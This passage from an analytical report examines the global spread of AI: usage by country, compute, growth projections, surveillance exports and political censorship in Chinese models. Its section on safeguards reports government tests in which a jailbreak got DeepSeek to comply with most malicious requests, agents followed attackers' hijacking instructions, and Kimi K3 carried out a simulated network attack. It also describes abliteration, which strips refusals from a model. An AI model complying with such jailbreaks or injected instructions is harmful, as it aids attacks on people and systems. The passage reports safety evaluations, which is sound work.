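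All of these numbers come from anonymised records of activity on Microsoft's platforms. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company scales up the records to account for people who use other devices or phones, across 147 economies. The estimates are presumably weaker where few people own a computer, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns of limited coverage in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The measure counts a student who tried a chatbot once the same as a programmer who uses one all day. It also leaves out people who benefit from AI without using it directly, such as most of the 38 million Indian farmers who received AI monsoon forecasts by text message.

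Anthropic's Economic Index measures AI use more closely by comparing each country's use of Claude with the size of its working-age population. A score of 1 means a country uses Claude as much as its population alone would predict. In September 2025 Anthropic put Singapore at 4.6, Canada at 2.9, Indonesia at 0.36, India at 0.27 and Nigeria at 0.2. Anthropic also found that 1% higher income per person went with 0.7% more use. At that rate, people in a country ten times as rich would use Claude about five times as much. Relative to income, people in the poorer country would use it twice as much, so their lower use doesn't suggest a lack of interest.

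In January 2026 Anthropic reported that income still explained much of the difference in usage between countries, although India was among the five largest users in total. The index covers only Anthropic's products, so it misses people who use ChatGPT, Gemini or a Chinese chatbot instead. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) began to classify what each conversation produces and to survey users about their work. Country-level figures of this kind would be more useful to development economists than another count of users.

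The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* divides countries more finely, by income group. In April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. Because these shares count only people who are already online, lack of internet access cannot explain the differences. The figures are old for this technology, but they show that a single average for the Global South is a weak guide to adoption in its poorest countries.

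The gap is smaller among companies. The World Bank surveyed firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, and found that about a fifth of those with 5 to 19 employees used AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* (World Bank, October 2026) gives a larger gap for any form of AI across surveyed firms of all sizes, with 23% using it in India and 43% in the United States. The gap is wider still for advanced uses. The survey left out informal businesses and those with fewer than five employees. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, nearly 90% of workers are in firms with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves. Most of the workers AI would have to reach are therefore in businesses the survey excluded or in the smallest ones it covered.

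### Where the compute and the models are

Using a chatbot requires a phone and an internet connection, but running a model or building on one requires computing power, which is distributed much less equally. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people and 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, or about one-thirtieth of the world average per person. According to the World Bank, only 5% of the region's data centres are equipped for AI.

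Vili Lehdonvirta, Bóxī Wú and Zoe Hawkins, researchers associated with the Oxford Internet Institute, sorted countries by the chips that large cloud companies offer there. Some countries have chips suited to training advanced models, others have only weaker chips better suited to running finished models, and many have none. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), by the same researchers, separates three kinds of control that people often lump together: whose territory a data centre stands on, which country's company runs it, and which country's company designed its chips. Olkaria would have scored well on territory but badly on the other two. The World Bank agrees that a local data centre does not end a country's dependence on foreign chips.

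Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had catalogued, and China about 15%. The catalogue covered only a minority of the world's AI compute, so these shares are rough. The scale of spending makes it hard to see poorer countries closing the gap by themselves. The World Bank puts this year's planned investment by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $775 billion, more than Argentina's annual output.

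Developing countries now attract about 40% of the world's new foreign investment projects in data centres. This share is based on the number of projects, so a small server hall counts as much as a campus that draws a gigawatt. Developing countries also supply about half of the world's exports of the products that go into AI systems, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand, none of which is African or low-income.

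China's reach looks greatest in data on open-weight models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Chinese developers' models accounted for about 17% of downloads in the year to August 2025, and American developers' models for just under 16%. On OpenRouter, the Chinese lead was two to one by July 2026. Neither figure measures all AI use, because software downloads many models automatically, a single copy can serve a million people or none, and most people who talk to an AI use a closed product such as ChatGPT.

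Microsoft (2026) estimated that use of DeepSeek was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, releases open-weight models and offers a free chatbot, an obvious attraction where few people can pay for a subscription. But its own app runs on servers that the company controls, and the machines needed to run a downloaded copy of a model are scarce in most of Africa.

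### How earlier technologies spread

Rich countries used the steam engine for about 80 years before lower-income countries adopted it widely, according to the World Bank. The delay was about 40 years for electricity and about 20 for computers and the internet. More than 70% of ChatGPT's traffic came from the United States when it appeared in November 2022, but within six months half came from middle-income countries.

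To catch up, a country needs to use new technologies widely as well as get them early. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied the spread of 25 technologies over two centuries. They distinguished the adoption lag, which is how long a technology takes to reach a country after its invention, from the intensity of use, which is how much people there eventually use it. For example, two countries might get their first telephones only ten years apart, but a generation later one might have a telephone in every home while the other has them only in ministries and hotels.

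Comin and Mestieri found that adoption lags have shrunk, so new technologies reach poor countries sooner than they used to. Over the same period, poor countries fell further behind in intensity, meaning how widely a technology is used once it arrives. Differences in lags help explain why incomes diverged in the nineteenth century, while differences in intensity account for the divergence in the twentieth.

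AI seems to fit this pattern unusually well. The lag has almost vanished for anyone with an internet connection, but the intensity gap is already large. Only 0.7% of internet users in low-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, and Indian firms trail American ones most in advanced uses. However, the technology is only three or four years old and still spreading everywhere, so early usage figures can't show where intensity will settle.

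The World Bank's explanation is that AI needs complements: electricity, internet connections, skills, local data and organisations that can change how they work. Factories likewise gained little from electric power until they changed their layouts to suit it. In sub-Saharan Africa in 2024, 32% of rural schools had no regular electricity, 68% had no consistent internet access, and 89% of ten-year-olds could not understand a simple text. Small improvements in these complements can matter a lot. In Mali, making an app for community health workers more reliable more than doubled the chance that they completed their minimum number of home visits.

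AI may need fewer complements than electricity did. People can speak to it in their own language over an ordinary phone call, and developers can shrink a model built for one narrow task until it runs on a phone without a connection. The Bank cites Nuru, an offline app that diagnosed crop diseases better than agricultural advisers did. A text-message tutor such as Rori needs little more than a basic phone and a weak signal. But each of these tools does only one job, and somebody has to build, test and maintain each one in every language.

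The World Bank compares Britain and India to illustrate the economic harm of adopting technology late. Britain was about four times as rich per person as India when the Industrial Revolution began and ten times as rich by the end of the twentieth century. Technology cannot explain all of that increase, since Britain ruled India for most of the period. The comparison is more an argument for acting early than an estimate of how much delay would hurt a country today.

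### Cheap labour and catch-up growth

Patel objected to Amodei that poor countries usually catch up by combining cheap labour with foreign capital, which stops working once AI and robots do the same work for less. These countries would lose training as well as wages, because people who moved from farms into factories or call centres learned skills they later used to make more valuable things. The objection applies wherever the AI is developed, since a Kenyan call centre can lose customers to software in Ohio even if nobody in Kenya uses AI.

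A made-up example shows why economists disagree about how AI will affect work sent to poor countries. Suppose a task takes one person a year and costs $40,000 in wages in a rich country and $10,000 in a poor one, plus $15,000 to manage the work from abroad. Sending it abroad saves $15,000. Now suppose AI lets one person do the work of four, so wages for the task fall to $10,000 at home and $2,500 abroad. If managing the work from abroad still costs $15,000, doing it there costs $17,500 in total, and the work moves back to the rich country. If AI also cuts the management cost to $5,000, by translating messages and checking quality, the total falls to $7,500 and the work stays abroad, but it needs only a quarter as many workers unless lower prices bring in more orders. If AI does the whole task for $1,000, wages no longer affect where it is done.

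The evidence so far is mixed. The World Bank cites a large online freelance platform on which jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. Results from one platform may not apply to long contracts with big outsourcing firms. The Bank also cites studies suggesting that AI could increase outsourcing by making workers more productive, and others that find no measurable effect. In India, monthly advertisements for the white-collar jobs most exposed to AI fell after generative AI arrived, especially for entry-level workers. In China, advertisements for highly educated entry-level workers fell similarly. These studies tracked advertisements, so they may miss jobs that firms fill in other ways.

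The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income ones. AI could make a further 16.2% of jobs in developing countries more productive, close to the 18.7% in rich countries. These figures suggest that few jobs in developing countries are at risk, but they cover only the jobs that people have now. The worry about catch-up growth is mostly about jobs they don't have yet, such as the office work that a farmer's daughter in Uganda might have found in 2040. A country with almost no call centres could still lose the chance to build that industry.

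Another reply is that AI creates new exports. Vietnam and Malaysia sell the electronics that go into data centres, and Malaysia has moved from assembling chips towards designing them. The World Bank reports that South Asian industries exposed to AI are attracting more international partnerships. But some of the new work pays poorly. In 2023, Kenyans who labelled data to train frontier models could earn as little as $1.32 an hour, when the minimum wage was about $1.20. Factories that supply the AI boom also tend to open in places that already have good ports, steady electricity and skilled engineers, which favours middle-income countries.

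Amodei answered that growth could come from within poor countries, with AI supplying the expertise they lack. The World Bank makes a more modest case, in which small firms would use AI for bookkeeping, marketing and customer service that only large firms can afford today. The Kenyan trial of AI business advice gives reason for caution, because the owners who were already doing well gained the most, if anyone did. Unlike exporters, shopkeepers who serve their neighbours also do not bring in foreign currency or learn from demanding foreign customers.

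Manufacturing is the part of the old route to development that generative AI threatens least for now, because generative AI does not do physical work such as sewing shirts. The World Bank expects that robots able to handle complex tasks could eventually make low wages less important in manufacturing too. How soon that happens depends on the cost of robots, which none of the adoption data cover.

### Projected gains from AI

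The World Bank says definitive evidence of AI speeding up economic growth is hard to find. Projections therefore start from assumptions about how productive AI makes each kind of worker, how many workers use it and how quickly the rest of the economy adjusts.

The Bank's most recent estimates, from August 2026, are of potential growth, the rate an economy can sustain when it uses its workers and equipment normally. In the most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth during the 2020s from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies, and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. Even in the Bank's worst case, developing economies grow faster than they did on average in the early 2020s.

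Developing economies can grow faster and still catch up more slowly if growth in advanced economies rises by more. With annual growth of 4.1% in developing economies and 1.2% in advanced ones, developing economies would double in size relative to advanced ones in about 25 years. If those rates rose to 4.9% and 3.6%, it would take about 56 years. People in poorer countries would be better off than without AI, but their economies would be smaller relative to rich ones than they would otherwise have been. The higher income matters more to a family that needs medicine, while relative size also matters to a government bargaining over the world's rules for AI.

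If present trends continue, the Bank expects productivity gains in advanced economies to be more than double those in developing ones, and it attributes about two-thirds of the difference to wider adoption there. If the gains were exactly double, say 2% and 1%, raising adoption in developing countries to the level of rich ones would lift their gain to about 1.7%. Most of the remaining difference presumably comes from the kinds of jobs people do, since AI helps an accountant more than someone who harvests cassava.

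*The Global Impact of AI: Mind the Gap* (2025), an International Monetary Fund paper by Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues, also finds that AI's effect on growth in advanced economies could be more than twice its effect in low-income countries. The paper's model of the world economy accounts for how exposed each country's industries are to AI, how well prepared the country is to use it, and whether it can get the necessary data and technology. Better preparation and access narrow the difference but are unlikely to close it. Export controls and cloud contracts can directly change a country's access, but even unlimited access to chips would not immediately change its mix of industries.

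The World Trade Organization was more hopeful about poorer countries catching up. In the scenarios in its *World Trade Report 2025*, AI raises productivity and lowers the cost of trading, for example by translating documents and helping firms comply with customs rules. By 2040, global output is 12% to 13% higher than without AI, and trade is 34% to 37% higher, depending on the scenario. If poorer countries stay behind in technology, incomes rise by 14% in high-income economies, 11% in middle-income ones and 8% in low-income ones. If low- and middle-income economies instead halve their digital infrastructure gap with rich countries and adopt AI more widely, their incomes rise by 15% and 14% respectively.

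The difference between 8% and 15% is probably the closest these projections come to estimating the loss from leaving the poorest countries out. It would be too high a value for *b* in the earlier formula for when waiting is worthwhile, at least for most proposed delays, because the better scenario adds cables, data centres and wider adoption all at once. Judging by the field trials, in which older models produced most of the measured gains, keeping only the newest models from poor countries for a few years would cause a much smaller loss. Keeping out cloud services and data centres would bring the loss closer to the full seven percentage points.

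All three institutions make some optimistic assumptions. The WTO's better scenario assumes that countries halve an infrastructure gap but doesn't say who would pay. The World Bank describes benefits that depend on electricity and internet connections, which it lends money for. However, the IMF and WTO projections predate the acceleration in AI that Amodei described in September 2026. If AI can soon do most office work unaided, estimates based on AI helping today's workers will understate output and may be badly wrong about who receives it. The World Bank sees early evidence that a growing share of AI's gains is going to the owners of technology and capital, who mostly live in rich countries.

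### The cost of technology blocs

These projections mostly assume an open world economy. In a 2022 WTO working paper, *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation*, Carlos Góes and Eddy Bekkers simulated a divided world economy. They sorted regions into an eastern and a western bloc by how similar their foreign policies were, then made trade between the blocs much more expensive. In one version they raised tariffs, and in the other, which they called full decoupling, they raised the underlying cost of trading so far that trade between the blocs almost stopped.

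In an ordinary trade model, a split like this does modest damage, because countries lose some cheap imports and make or buy substitutes. In Góes and Bekkers's model, firms also learn from the goods they import, so a factory that buys advanced machinery picks up some of the knowledge that went into it. Cutting that trade slows learning year after year. With this effect included, welfare (roughly, what people can afford to consume) falls by more than 10% in some regions. Poorer regions lose the most because they have the most to learn from richer ones.

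The same mechanism makes the choice of bloc matter, because a region loses more if it is cut off from the most advanced suppliers. Countries in between would therefore have an economic reason to stay close to whichever side leads in technology, and a stronger reason to avoid choosing at all. This result depends on how much firms learn from imports. People also learn from published research, foreign universities and open-weight models, which may remain available even if trade in machinery stops.

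| Study | What changes | Effect on poorer countries | Effect on richer countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank, most optimistic scenario | AI spreads | Growth potential up 0.8 percentage points a year in the 2020s | Up 2.4 points a year |
| WTO, no catch-up | AI spreads unevenly | Income up 8% (low-income) or 11% (middle-income) by 2040 | Up 14% |
| WTO, with catch-up | Infrastructure gap halves and AI spreads widely | Income up 15% (low-income) or 14% (middle-income) by 2040 | Gains continue |
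| Góes and Bekkers | The world economy splits into two blocs | Welfare losses of more than 10% in some regions | Smaller losses in most cases |

The table's figures cannot be combined by subtracting 10 from 15 to conclude that a poor country gains 5% if AI spreads through a divided world. Some figures measure growth rates, while others measure income or welfare, and each study groups countries in its own way. Góes and Bekkers also do not model an AI boom, and the WTO's AI scenarios do not include a split into rival blocs.

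Even in matching units, each effect would depend on the other. A hypothetical low-income country might have an income in 2040 of 100 in an open world without AI, 115 in an open world with widely shared AI, and 90 in a divided world without AI. In a divided world with AI, its income could be 94 if it could buy AI from only one bloc and lacked the trade to make good use of it, or 108 if AI supplied expertise that the country had previously gained from imports. Answering the question would require running all four cases in a single model with the same countries, dates and assumptions.

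Góes and Bekkers also studied full decoupling, which is much more drastic than an AI bloc. It would stop Kenya from buying Chinese machinery if Kenya sided with the West. A country in an American or Chinese AI bloc might still trade shirts, tea and tractors with everyone, and its losses would then be far smaller. For example, it could pay more for cloud services because only one side's companies may bid, or lose access to a cheap open-weight model.

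Dividing AI into rival blocs causes some problems even without trade barriers. The World Bank advises developing countries to buy from several suppliers so that none can exploit their dependence, but warns that chips, cloud services and models from different countries may not work together and may come with conflicting rules. A country that tries to avoid these problems by building everything itself loses the savings from serving a world market. For example, Kenya, Ghana and Senegal would each pay less for a shared AI system than for one of their own.

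The cost of division doesn't clearly support or undermine the rules-first argument. Losing some trade now may be worth it if every country later joins one system, as Amodei hopes. But poor countries would bear the heaviest losses in the meantime and have the least say in whether the split was temporary.

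## Whether imported AI strengthens authoritarian rule

Some people fear that imported Chinese AI could help authoritarian rulers, make democracies less free, or bind the countries that buy it to China's bloc. There is fairly good evidence that surveillance AI helps existing autocrats. Studies have found no damage to mature democracies so far, although weak ones may be at risk. Hardly anyone has tested whether the technology binds a country to a bloc.

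### Protest and police purchases in China

The best evidence that AI can help a government control its people comes from inside China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records. They identified 28,023 contracts between mostly local security agencies and companies that make facial-recognition AI.

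Local police bought more of the technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 events in a quarter, purchases in the next quarter rose by 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 contracts, compared with an average of 1.7. A fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for its police, so the economists also used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. When protests are breaking out around China, a thunderstorm can affect whether one happens in a particular city, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software. Unrest that depended on the weather had a larger effect on purchases, of about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

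Testing whether facial recognition reduces protest is harder, because police buy it where they expect trouble. The economists therefore compared how different places reacted to similar weather. Weather that usually leads to unrest led to less of it where the police already had more facial recognition. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools had no such effect.

Police who bought the software also bought more high-resolution cameras, so the result probably reflects a wider upgrade. A fall in reported protests could also mean that journalists had become more afraid to cover them. Beraja and colleagues think this unlikely, because Chinese censors have generally allowed reports of local unrest. The researchers do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

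Agencies with more of the technology later hired fewer police and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This supports a modest version of Amodei's idea that AI could replace human enforcers, though people still make the arrests. The contracts also helped the companies. Two years after its first contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about 49% more software. Such contracts also roughly tripled the chance that a company would start exporting.

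### Exports of facial recognition

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) searched company websites and news reports and found 1,636 deals to export the technology between 2008 and 2021. Chinese companies made 250 of them and American companies 215. In "smart city" projects, which include camera networks for watching urban areas, Chinese companies made the most deals, with 158, followed by German companies with 124. The data also include an Israeli sale to Brazil's federal police.

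Autocracies and weak democracies generally import less advanced technology than mature democracies with similar economies, but they are about as likely to import surveillance AI. This contrast between surveillance AI and other advanced technology is much larger for Chinese sales. Relative to other advanced technology, autocracies and weak democracies are about 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from China. American companies' sales show no such bias toward either group. Three of the 23 American companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had announced limits on such exports, but the pattern of American sales was similar before the first of these limits in 2018. Chinese aid does not explain the pattern of Chinese sales, because countries that received more aid were not more likely to buy.

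Autocracies and weak democracies may buy Chinese surveillance AI in response to unrest. They were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import it in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher. The estimate is only just distinguishable from chance, and annual data cannot show whether the unrest came before the purchase. But the economists found no such increase in mature democracies, in imports of other advanced technology, or in purchases of American surveillance AI.

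Elections also got worse in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. Each extra standard deviation of these imports was associated with a fall of 0.56 on an index of how free and fair elections are, which is large given that the standard deviation between countries is about 0.7. One of the 21 heavier importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 lighter importers. With so few countries, a gap at least that large would appear by chance almost one time in five.

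These figures do not show that the imports caused the decline. A ruler determined to stay in power might buy cameras, buy weapons and harass the opposition all at once, and the cameras might contribute little to the decline. Beraja and colleagues themselves suggest that the imports and the decline may both result from a move towards tighter control. They found that imports of Chinese weapons, like those of AI, rose with unrest.

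The buyer's own politics seem to matter more than the seller's nationality. When autocracies and weak democracies bought American surveillance AI during unrest, their elections worsened slightly more than when they bought Chinese systems, though the American estimate is less certain. Elections did not get worse in mature democracies that bought Chinese systems. The study groups weak democracies with autocracies, so it cannot show whether imported AI pushes a country with real but fragile elections towards dictatorship.

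### Safe cities in Africa

Huawei and other companies sell "safe city" systems, which connect street cameras to police command centres. Kenya bought one of the first in Africa. *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa*, by the American privacy group EPIC, says Huawei connected 1,800 high-definition cameras and 200 traffic systems across Nairobi in 2014 and built a command centre to support more than 9,000 police officers. Huawei credits its technology with a 46% fall in crime in the areas it covered. EPIC disputes this and says a lack of data makes the benefits hard to establish.

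In March 2026, the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, published a survey of smart-city surveillance in 11 African countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Egypt. Chinese companies had supplied all 11. The researchers found that governments had often used systems meant for public safety against opposition politicians, peaceful dissidents and human rights activists, the South China Morning Post reported. This is direct evidence of misuse, but it doesn't show what the same governments would have done without the equipment. They might have monitored fewer people, or used informers instead.

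Carter and Carter, in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, use a global sample of countries to estimate how technology from Huawei affected digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, filtering, and repression of people for what they posted online. For each country that received the technology, they use data from countries that did not to estimate what would have happened without it. The effect depended on the political institutions a country already had.

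An earlier version of *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* covered only Africa, where autocracies had received 81% of Huawei's transfers. The working paper explains why institutions might matter so much. In a democracy, transparency laws and independent journalists can help citizens find out when officials misuse a system, and officials who break privacy laws are more likely to be prosecuted. Autocratic governments face fewer such constraints.

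These results partly support the doubts of internet scholars Yoo and Mueller about the political effects of Chinese infrastructure. In *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa*, Gagliardone (2020) accepts that some governments have abused Chinese surveillance systems, but argues that other concerns rest on assumptions and ambiguities. The sceptics have a good case against the idea that equipment makes governments authoritarian. But a system that only helps people who are already in power and willing to abuse it could still entrench them.

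### Political censorship in Chinese models

Language models could affect politics differently, by changing what people read. China's rules require them to uphold "core socialist values". *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, describes the test a developer must pass before launching a model publicly. The developer submits 2,000 questions on risky topics, and the model must refuse or give an approved kind of answer at least 90% of the time. It may refuse no more than 5% of harmless questions.

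In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. The other five models refused at most 2.8% of the time. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

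Pan and Xu conclude that regulation is probably an important cause of Chinese models' avoidance of these topics, but say that their study cannot prove it. If the models avoided the topics simply because they learned from censored Chinese text, asking in English should have removed most of the difference, and it did not. The gap shrank on less sensitive topics, which suggests that general weakness was not the main cause either. The Chinese model that refused least came out before the 2023 rules took effect, though its academic origins could also explain its openness.

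The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has tested DeepSeek's models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that they repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. The rates were still fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 matched such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones.

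CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, so it has a stake in the rivalry with China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the DeepSeek results to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", and his department ordered the June 2026 cut-off of Anthropic's models. CAISI's political test looks only for Chinese Communist Party narratives, so a model that repeated the US government's talking points could get a perfect score. But Pan and Xu independently found censorship in Chinese models, so bias at CAISI cannot account for the main finding.

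These tests mostly concern China, but a reader in Nairobi may care more about answers on Kenya. CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 37 countries and territories, including Kenya. On sensitive topics such as human rights or political opposition, about one in three of Kimi K2.5's answers and one in four of DeepSeek V3.2's switched to official Chinese messages. When CEIAS asked how Australia views the international order, for example, Kimi's answer soon turned to Communist Party leadership and China's "peaceful development". Sensitive topics triggered these answers regardless of the country's relations with Beijing. The models answered questions about food, geography and most economic subjects normally, except when the questions concerned Taiwan.

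| Model | What the test counted | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, tested by CAISI | Answers matching misleading party talking points | 5% | 12% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, tested by CAISI | Party talking points the model agreed with | 7% | 26% |
| Kimi K2.5, tested by CEIAS | Answers on the ten most sensitive topics with substantial Chinese messaging | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, tested by CEIAS | The same | 35% | 75% |
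| GLM-5, tested by CEIAS | The same | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5, tested by CEIAS | The same | About 14% | About 14% |

The CEIAS percentages are higher partly because they cover only the topics that caused the most trouble. CEIAS asked each question only once in each language and used Anthropic's Claude to score the answers. It reached the models through OpenRouter, where hosting companies may add their own instructions. Because the models differ widely, a ministry can reduce the problem by choosing carefully among them.

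Language may matter less when people use the companies' own chatbots. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots on around 30 topics. The chatbots gave almost the same refusals and official answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. CAISI usually downloads open-weight models and runs them itself, so filters on the companies' own services might explain the difference.

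Political details in a prompt can also make AI-written code less secure. CEIAS cites tests by the security company CrowdStrike in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time. Adding a politically sensitive detail, such as saying the code was for use in Tibet, raised the likelihood of severe flaws by up to half.

Models made outside China have political leanings too. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and then rate how favourable each description was. The ratings varied with the language of the question and the region where the model was made. American models also differed from one another, mainly over progressive values. The most conservative and nationalist ratings came from two models designed for Arabic, including one from G42, the company that was to lead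 the infrastructure work at Olkaria. A Kenyan ministry that avoided Chinese AI would therefore still have to choose among models that reflect other people's political assumptions.

Models' leanings on foreign policy do not closely follow their country of origin. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan gave models more than 400 international crises to resolve. The Chinese model DeepSeek tended towards aggressive responses, but so did two American models, Google's Gemini and a small version of Meta's Llama. State censorship still differs from an ordinary slant because a government can punish a company for allowing a forbidden answer.

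These tests show that people who rely on some Chinese models will get worse information about certain political subjects, but none measured whether the answers changed anyone's opinions or votes. Worse information could make a democracy less free if one such model became the main source of news or schoolbooks. For now, users can often spot the official slogans and ask another model.

### Whether retraining removes the censorship

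A country could download an open-weight model and retrain it, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek-R1. In *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report, Colville, Yang and colleagues doubt that this removes all of the Chinese government's influence. They tested models from ten companies, including some built on Chinese models, and found traces of official messaging in models from every company. Some developers had used abliteration, a technique that stops a model from refusing to answer. The altered models answered more questions, but some answers still followed the Chinese government's framing. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which counters foreign propaganda, funded the study.

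A more hopeful result came from CTGT, an American AI company. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how CTGT trained a new model for financial work on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a method called distillation. CTGT then compared the two models on 152 pairs of questions, each made up of one question about China and a similar one about something else. DeepSeek's model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model said that evidence showed the Chinese state had held them in "internment-type facilities".

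These results are compatible because the methods differ. Abliteration keeps most of the original model, including how it learned to describe events. CTGT trained a separate model on lessons about pricing options, which may have contained little political content to copy. CTGT has not established why the censorship did not carry over, and it tested only one pair of models. It also sells distilled models, though it says its customers' models do not use Chinese models.

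Retraining can also add censorship. Colville and colleagues report that people in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates have adapted Chinese models to censor human rights content or promote narrower definitions of rights. Restrictions added this way would reflect local politics more than Beijing's, and an authoritarian government could add them to an American open-weight model too.

### Safeguards against misuse

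Criminals or governments can also use open-weight models for cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. In its 2025 tests, CAISI tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model then complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Programs that used the DeepSeek model to carry out tasks were also 12 times more likely than those using the American models to follow an attacker's malicious instructions.

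Later Chinese models have done better on some of these tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even with a jailbreak, and that no publicly known attack hijacked it. But it never refused to work on attacks on software when CAISI stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the biology answers were correct, so this test measures willingness to help more than danger.

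Part of this gap comes from the difference between closed and open models. CAISI tested the closed American models with their developers' extra filters switched on. A developer cannot make people who download an open-weight model use such filters, and users can also remove the safeguards inside the model. An American company that released the weights of its strongest model would have the same problem.

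In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute joined CAISI in testing Kimi K3, shortly before its planned release as an open-weight model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. The best American models completed the attack in six or seven attempts out of ten. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-run bank would be much harder to attack, though a small hospital with old software might not be.

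One article in Just Security proposes American testing standards for resistance to jailbreaks, hijacking and foreign political influence, and says that, on the evidence to date, no Chinese model would come close to passing. Such standards could help buyers in poorer countries if independent bodies ran the tests and applied them equally to American models. If only the United States set the standards, they could also serve as a trade barrier. They would not stop a criminal from downloading a model that failed.

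### Ties to the supplier's bloc

The clearest sign that surveillance systems bind buyers to China is how buyers finance them. ADF Magazine, published by the US military's Africa Command, quotes the Institute of Development Studies as saying that large loans require buyers to use Chinese technology and services. Nigeria has spent more than $470 million, the most of the 11 countries in the institute's survey. Guinea signed a $56 million agreement in March 2026. A borrower that switches suppliers must still repay its loan, and would also have to pay to replace thousands of cameras.

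Some agreements link technology to rules more directly. According to Colville and colleagues, Chinese officials and African heads of state agreed in September 2024 on a plan that included Chinese help with AI in return for African support for China's approach to AI security. A government that signs such a plan commits to little in practice and can still buy American cloud services.

Autocracies buy surveillance AI from both American and Chinese companies. Beraja and colleagues found that domestic unrest predicted Chinese sales, but Chinese aid did not. This suggests that many buyers are responding to unrest more than aligning themselves with a foreign power. To test whether buying the technology draws governments into a bloc, researchers would have to compare their votes, treaties and purchases before and after they bought it, and none of these studies does that.

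### Why stronger AI could be different

The export data end in 2021, before ChatGPT appeared, and facial recognition performs only one task. Gupta and Reddie (2026) point out in *The LLM Mirage* that Africa, South-East Asia and Latin America are importing surveillance tools that are not language models. They argue that specialised AI systems often need only modest hardware. Ukraine's army, for example, uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on chips roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200. Controls on the most advanced chips therefore do little to keep facial recognition from an autocrat. Limits on sales to abusive police forces would address that danger more directly, but they would have to cover American, German and Israeli companies too.

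More powerful AI could strengthen rulers far more than these studies suggest. A camera system can identify people at a protest, but officers still have to check the matches, find the organisers and arrest them. This limits how many people a government can pursue. If AI took over those jobs too, as Amodei fears, the effect might be much larger than the number of cameras a country has bought would suggest. The reassuring results from mature democracies might not last either, because fewer officials would be left to refuse an order or talk to a journalist.

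Access to a frontier model could be harder to abuse than a camera network, because the company selling it can refuse to help police compile a list of dissidents. This protection depends on the company and its government being willing to use it, and it does not apply to open-weight models. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that the best Chinese models, many of them open-weight, were only about eight months behind the best American ones.

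## Earlier technologies shared before or after rules were set

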